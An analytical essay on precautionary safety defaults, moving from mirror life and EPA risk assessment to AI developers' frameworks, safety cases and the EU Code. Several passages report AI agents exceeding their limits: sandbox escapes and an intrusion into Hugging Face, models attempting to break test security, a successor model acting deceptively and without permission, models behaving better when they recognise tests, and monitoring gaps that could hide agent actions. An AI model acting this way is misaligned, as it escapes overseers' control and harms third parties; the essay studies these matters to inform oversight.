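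Few people in the field seem to want to create mirror life. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that nearly everyone agrees it would be a bad idea, but adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists are pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. However, RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

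The case for a strict default is unusually strong here because it would sacrifice so little. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, without making a living mirror cell. Competition with a rival isn't a good reason to hurry either, because a country with its own mirror bacteria would be no better protected against somebody else's. This differs from the regulator's case, in which the country was safer with its own restricted technology than with a rival's unrestricted one. The unilateralist's curse also applies, and it will get worse as more laboratories acquire the necessary skills.

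Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a RAND plan for the United States to work with other scientific powers, especially China, to stop anyone from making the first mirror organism. RAND thinks rules that officials adjust as they learn would offer little protection because there are few reliable warning signs. That seems right about loosening the final restriction. The NIH could adjust its rules every three months because a bad result in the polyoma tests would have meant some infected mice in a sealed laboratory, whereas the first successful mirror bacterium might itself be the disaster. Somebody could build a version that depends on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but that would teach others most of what they needed to build one without that dependence.

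It is therefore hard to say what would count as convincing evidence of safety. Researchers could look for it without making anything that reproduces, for example by testing whether immune cells respond to mirror proteins or measuring how much food in soil and seawater a mirror bacterium could use. Supporters of the default should say openly that if the builders can't supply enough evidence this way, the ban will in practice be permanent, because the experiments that could justify lifting it are forbidden.

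### Official rules for dropping an assumption

The EPA has argued for decades about its default assumptions, such as that tumours in animals indicate a risk to people. In *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), the National Research Council, which advises the American government, told the agency to keep using such defaults, but to state each one, explain the scientific and policy reasons for it, and publish criteria for departing from it. The council's committee couldn't agree on the criteria. Finkel, a member, argued for keeping plausible cautious defaults until the evidence against them was strong, while other members wanted the agency to adopt the best current science sooner.

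The agency already had one good example. Some chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats because a protein builds up in the animals' kidneys, and people make no significant amount of any similar protein. Under a 1991 policy, assessors could disregard those tumours if researchers showed that droplets increased in the kidney cells, that the droplets contained this protein, and that the expected pattern of kidney damage followed. A company that wanted the exception therefore knew which experiments to run. The exception covered only these kidney tumours, so assessors still had to consider any liver tumours the same chemical caused.

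Under the agency's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), assessors now analyse all the evidence first and use a default only where something important is missing or too uncertain. They still extrapolate in a straight line to low doses unless they understand how the chemical causes cancer and have good evidence that the risk doesn't follow that line. The new order matters most when the evidence is mixed. The 1994 approach requires somebody to show that the default should be dropped, whereas assessors now first have to decide whether they need a default at all, which gives interested parties another decision to dispute.

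The Council returned to the question in *Science and Decisions* (2009), where it recommended dropping a default only when an alternative is "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible. It also drew attention to unstated defaults. For instance, assessors often leave untested chemicals out of their calculations, which amounts to assuming that they are harmless.

"Clearly" is vague, and it should probably mean different things for different decisions. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a regulator should keep a cautious default until she is at least 90% confident that the danger isn't real. If the two errors are equally bad, 50% confidence is enough.

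The choice of default also affects who pays for research. A company has a reason to fund tests if its chemical is presumed dangerous until proven safe, and a reason to avoid them if it is presumed safe. This favours cautious defaults where tests are cheap, provided companies must publish unfavourable results.

### Writing a default that can change

A default is easier to change sensibly if its authors write down the conditions at the start, before anyone knows whom the results will favour. The regulator, who doesn't yet have a rival, might write:

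- Restrict the technology. Restricting it unnecessarily loses 20, and letting a dangerous technology proceed loses 700 more than restricting it would.
- Let it proceed if the probability of danger falls below 2.8%. Halt it if the probability rises above 82%.
- Count a test as evidence only if its designers have shown that it catches known dangers, and publish every result.
- Recalculate the losses if a rival starts work, a treaty stops one, or a cheaper safeguard becomes available.
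- Review the default every year and after any serious accident. Anyone may propose a change, and the regulator must answer in public.
- If a review doesn't take place, the restriction stays but any emergency powers lapse.

The percentages come from the original table of losses, so she would have to replace them whenever the losses changed. They also tell researchers how much evidence she needs. Suppose she starts at 10%, and a test catches 80% of dangers and never raises a false alarm. After one clean result, the probability of danger is

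(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%

which is low enough to let the technology proceed. If she had started at 20%, one clean result would leave her at 4.8%, and she would need a second. The second test has to be able to find dangers that the first one missed. Running the same test twice and getting the same answer tells her very little.

If a review is missed, whether a rule should stay or expire depends on which mistake would be harder to undo. A restriction on mirror life should stay, because the harm from letting it lapse could be irreversible. But a government's power to search people's homes should expire, because otherwise officials could keep it by never holding the review.

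Whoever sets the default should also say who may change the conditions. An organisation that sets a limit for itself can rewrite it when obeying it becomes expensive, which is a problem for AI companies that promise to pause. The regulator could require anyone who wants to loosen the default to get the agreement of an outside body that has nothing to gain from the technology. She could let her own staff tighten it immediately for up to 90 days, so that a mistake would not last long.

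## Setting safety defaults for advanced AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, have written safety defaults for themselves. Each names capabilities that would make a model dangerous and promises extra safeguards for any model that has them. But tests often can't confirm that a model has these capabilities or rule them out, and the developer still has to choose safeguards while it finds out.

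### Precautionary ratings

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company's policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. But the model did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some related tasks, and some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic therefore couldn't rule out that the model needed the safeguards.

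Results like these are hard to interpret because quick tests are better at clearing a model than at convicting it. A model that fails written questions about dangerous biology probably can't guide anyone through the laboratory work, but one that passes may still be little help at the bench. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, all of the dangerous ones pass the test, and so do 40% of the harmless ones. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous is

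0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 22%

The developer can clear the models that fail, but it has to decide what to assume about the rest.

In its announcement, Anthropic says its policy requires it to raise its safeguards unless it has determined that a model is far enough below a threshold. It also says the policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution" with Opus 4, which makes the decision sound more voluntary than the rule does. A similar distinction confused a reader of the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, who asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as though it had. If a developer's other promises depend on a model's rating, it should decide in advance whether those promises apply to both kinds of model.

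The ASL-3 safeguards include separate AI models that monitor requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous biological information. Anthropic expected these models to need only moderate extra computing, but they sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls to stop anyone from stealing Opus 4. Some of this work would have been useful even if Opus 4 did not need the protections, because Anthropic wanted to find faults in its safeguards before it depended on them. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

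OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent High for biology and chemistry in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, High for cybersecurity in February 2026. Both times, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. In December 2025, OpenAI had begun planning as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity, so it no longer waited for a worrying test result before preparing.

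| Decision | Assumption | Trigger | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | The model could significantly help people with basic training to make or use weapons of mass destruction | Clearly better results than an earlier model, and outside testers' reports | Extra computing, some blocked legitimate questions, over 100 security controls |
| OpenAI, July 2025: High in biology for ChatGPT agent | The model could help a novice cause severe biological harm | A possibility that OpenAI could not exclude | Extra monitoring and refusals |
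| OpenAI, February 2026: High in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex | The model could make serious cyberattacks easier | A possibility that OpenAI could not exclude | Extra monitoring, and checks on people who wanted it for security work |
| OpenAI, August 2026: possible Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra | The model could attack well-protected systems without human help | Strong early test results and experts' assessments | Paused work, delayed training and release, more monitoring |

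When a developer announces that it "cannot rule out" a danger, it has to mean that the danger is likely enough to matter, since nobody can rule out anything completely. These announcements don't include the probability that developers consider high enough. A developer that thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should add the safeguards once the danger's probability reaches 1%, while one that thinks it is three times as bad should wait until 25%. If developers published the threshold they used, outsiders could at least see whether it changed when a rating became expensive.

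### Astra and the Critical threshold

The August 2026 decision went furthest, because a Critical rating restricts what a company may do with a model even before releasing it. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them with no human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

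On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of known security flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

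The precautionary assumption was therefore correct, at least by OpenAI's own assessment. One case doesn't show how often such assumptions are right, but if OpenAI had waited for certainty, it would have spent 25 days developing a Critical model under rules meant for a High one.

It is harder to say how much the precaution delayed OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. But OpenAI was also responding to an incident in July, when agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so it would probably have paused some work even if Astra had been less capable.

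OpenAI gives a clearer figure for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing it monitors. Suppose monitoring adds $20 million to a $100 million computing bill and would prevent half of the harm from a $2 billion accident. It is then worthwhile if an accident is more than 2% likely. Safeguards can also restrict users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems, and it at first limited the model's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers.

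OpenAI judged that with these safeguards Astra was safe enough to release. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its failure rate was about a fifth of the older model's, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

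1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59%

The attempts wouldn't really be independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI needs its other defences, such as systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations.

Another set of tests gave models a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Good results may also not carry over to the next model. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a newspaper interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the successor's release in September, less than a month after releasing Astra. If OpenAI had assumed that each version would behave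 at least as well as the last, it might have required fewer tests and missed these problems.

### A trial with 153 novices

OpenAI settled whether Astra was Critical fairly quickly because an AI can demonstrate a cyberattack on a computer. Testing biological capabilities takes longer because someone has to try the work in a laboratory. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that stood in for more dangerous work, and let about half of them use AI models from mid-2025.

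About four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core task, compared with about five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the separate tasks and estimated that models made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small to show that the biological precautions of 2025 were unnecessary. Even if models doubled a novice's chance of completing the core task, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial with about 76 people in each group would fail to find a statistically significant difference roughly seven times out of ten.

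The estimate of 1.4 doesn't show that the precautions were justified either, because the interval includes the possibility of no benefit. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85% chance that the models helped and about a 13% chance that they at least doubled the success rate. A developer that counts a doubling as significant help should keep its safeguards if it requires them at a 1% probability of such help, but can drop them if its threshold is 25%. The trial doesn't resolve the disagreement between developers with these two thresholds, because they disagree about the threshold rather than the facts.

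The trial made it less plausible that mid-2025 models would turn most novices into competent virologists, because a fivefold improvement on a typical task is well outside the interval. But the trial tested only novices, and trained people or organised groups might get more help from the same models, or less.

The trial is even weaker evidence about newer models. If the mid-2025 models had helped a great deal, later, more capable ones almost certainly would too. But later models may help a great deal even though the mid-2025 models didn't. A trial like this can therefore justify tightening the default for future models more easily than relaxing it. Such trials also take months, so developers will usually have replaced the tested models by the time the results are out.

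Developers could keep the trial's results useful for longer by giving the same quick tests to the models in the trial and to each new model. If a new model scored about the same, the trial would still be a reasonable guide to it. If it scored far higher, the developer would return to a precautionary assumption until somebody ran another trial.

### Pausing only with a lead

This kind of uncertainty was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. It had previously promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced that promise with a commitment to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause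 if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Another argument is that a precautionary rating gives a company a weak case for asking governments and competitors to act, because the company can say only that it hasn't ruled out a danger. Anthropic also thought that a single company couldn't provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a powerful state.

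The argument about competitors is sound in some circumstances, as it was for the regulator whose rival would build whatever she halted. But the old policy would have required the company to act when a model crossed a threshold, whatever it thought about its competitors, and critics were sorry to lose that advantage. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), an article in Transformer, treated the change as the end of a whole approach to safety.

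A more basic problem arises if every developer adopts the rule. At most one company can have a significant lead, and in a close race none does. Suppose three companies are level, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if they all continue and a 4% chance if they all pause to improve their safeguards. If only the most careful one pauses, the chance rises to 11%. The rule would keep that company from adding 1 percentage point to the risk by pausing alone, but it wouldn't help bring about the joint pause that would remove 6 points. If the company could check what the others were doing, it could just as safely promise to pause if they did, and the joint pause would happen if all three made that promise.

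The company also has to judge how far ahead of its competitors it is. It wants customers to believe its model is the best, but it can avoid a pause by concluding that its competitors are close behind. An outside body could make that judgement more credibly.

OpenAI's framework has included a milder exception based on competitors' actions since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may loosen its requirements, but it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the other company. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. It had just paused some of its training while competitors were free to continue, which makes it harder to argue that competition prevents any company from stopping.

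Anthropic's new policy still allows it to slow down. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which was then clearly ahead, should hold back its next top models until the end of the year unless somebody caught up. He advised against announcing this because an agreement between competitors might break competition law. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence"), Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

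### Test environments that were not sealed

All of these policies rely on testing, and developers had usually assumed that testing a dangerous model was safe. They run such tests in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep a model off the internet and out of other people's systems. The attack on Hugging Face began in one of these tests. Then, on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI reveals a close call with an out-of-control model").

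The assumption had also allowed gaps in monitoring, which seem harmless if the environment is sealed. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. Suppose a sandbox fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs and monitoring misses a tenth of the failures. Over 100,000 runs, a company should expect about 10 unnoticed escapes if it monitors every run and 100 if it monitors none. Monitoring every run will help less if some faults disable both the sandbox and the monitoring.

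A leaky sandbox also weakens the case for testing before release. Recall the company for which a decisive test was worth 8.5 and immediate release was worth 4.5, with a 5% chance that its product was dangerous and would do 100 units of harm. If a dangerous product had a one-in-five chance of escaping during the test and doing all that harm, the average loss would rise by

0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1

and testing would be worth 7.5. That is still the better choice. But the models that most need testing are also the likeliest to get out, and if a dangerous product always escaped, testing would be worth only 3.5. The company would in effect have released the product and paid for the test as well.

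OpenAI now assumes that a sandbox may fail. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors all internal use of such models with tools, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. IT之家 reports that a central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

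OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after those teams of models had found previously unknown flaws and OpenAI had fixed them (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, said they had found several more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden some of the agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the summer's attack was not an isolated failure.

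### Safety cases before further training

After the September incident, OpenAI also proposed a different default for training. Under a capability threshold, the developer continues work until a test gives a reason to stop, whereas a safety case requires the developer to justify going ahead. Anthropic has adopted the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of a safety case, which is roughly a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Ideally, the argument ends with an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

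*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Engineers in other dangerous industries have long written such arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, went further than the company's earlier policies. It said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes AI behave in ways that are harder to analyse than the behaviour of an aircraft or a reactor.

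The guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave, how they contain it and how they watch it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), describes how people would use the resulting document:

- Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
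- The run stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.
- If a new finding undermines the case, the company has a plan ready to pause every run that depends on it.

Like the regulator's list, these are conditions for changing a default, written down in advance. The vetoes make caution easier. If three leaders would each independently miss a serious flaw 30% of the time, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. If each would also wrongly block a sound run 5% of the time, about 14% of sound runs would stop. That seems a reasonable tradeoff when missing a danger is much worse than blocking a sound run. But three people who read the same document will tend to miss the same things, so the written dissent may do more good than another veto.

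The correction for flawed arguments applies here too. Suppose the estimated chance of a serious escape in a safety case is 1 in 100,000. If there is a 5% chance that the case is flawed, and a 2% chance of a serious escape if it is flawed, the overall probability is about 0.1%, a hundred times the stated figure. Two environments that people had assumed would hold have already failed, so a 5% chance of a flaw doesn't look pessimistic.

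thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed all of them, but that they wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He worries about the habit of listing risks one by one, which leaves out any that nobody has thought of. He also wants a blocked or abandoned attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident, and wants more people to have vetoes, including the board and technical staff. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

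David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major releases, resigned in October, arguing that current tests can't guarantee that a model will behave safely after release and that finding problems by releasing models "guarantees periodic failures" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

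If Robinson is right about the tests, nobody can yet write a complete safety case for the most capable models. A strict rule would then stop the training of these models until the science improved. OpenAI's softer rule requires documents now and makes a full safety case a goal. OpenAI resumed training three days after publishing the guidelines, while it was still working on a framework to put them into practice. The repairs it had made may have justified this, but a company that can proceed with an incomplete case needs to say how much can be missing before it must stop.

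Outside assessors could make that judgement harder to bend. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, among them METR and Apollo Research, whose work will complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing whether:

- training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions;
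- demanding tests can provoke such behaviour;
- models have attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Each of these is specific enough for a critic to show that OpenAI is wrong. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

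### Safety margins in the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to the bridge engineers' approach. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. Signatories define levels of risk in measurable terms, say which levels are acceptable, and include a safety margin when they judge whether a model is within them. The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after testing, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that someone gets around. A signatory should go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with the margin included.

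The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be. Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous for general release if it can complete 60% of a set of simulated attacks, and that better tools have raised such scores by up to 20 percentage points in the months after release. The developer should then add its safeguards at 40%. A model that scores 45% gets the same treatment as it would from a company that "cannot rule out" the danger, but outsiders can check the 20 points against the record. If a later model gained 30 points, outsiders could see that the margin had been too small. The margin may need to be wider where the score depends on how testers treat cheating, as it did in METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol. But a company should choose one margin to cover improvements, weak tests and failing safeguards together, because separate margins would compound as the EPA's cautious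 assumptions did.

The Code makes no exception for a company whose competitors are going ahead. If Anthropic judged the risk from a model unacceptable but had no significant lead, its February 2026 policy would let it continue, while the Code would require it to stop. The company makes the first judgement about what is acceptable, so it might avoid the conflict by deciding that the risk is tolerable. But it would have to justify that decision to European regulators, which is more than its own policy requires. OpenAI (2026) has published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the Code and a similar Californian law, but the company says its own Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

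### Thresholds that competitors share

By the start of December 2026, OpenAI was also asking for common rules. InfoCom reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross one. They say that OpenAI's pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Shared thresholds would deal with the weakness in Anthropic's rule, because three evenly matched companies would all have to stop at the same point. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.

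Developers would also need a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and combining it with other tests. Perplexity is useful as a trigger because the rule can apply before anyone settles whether a model is dangerous. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

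Developers teach models much of that reasoning through reinforcement learning, the training stage covered by OpenAI's safety-case guidelines. A model could therefore become considerably more dangerous without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone. The other tests would have to detect the danger, and if their results were unclear, each developer would again have to choose what to assume.
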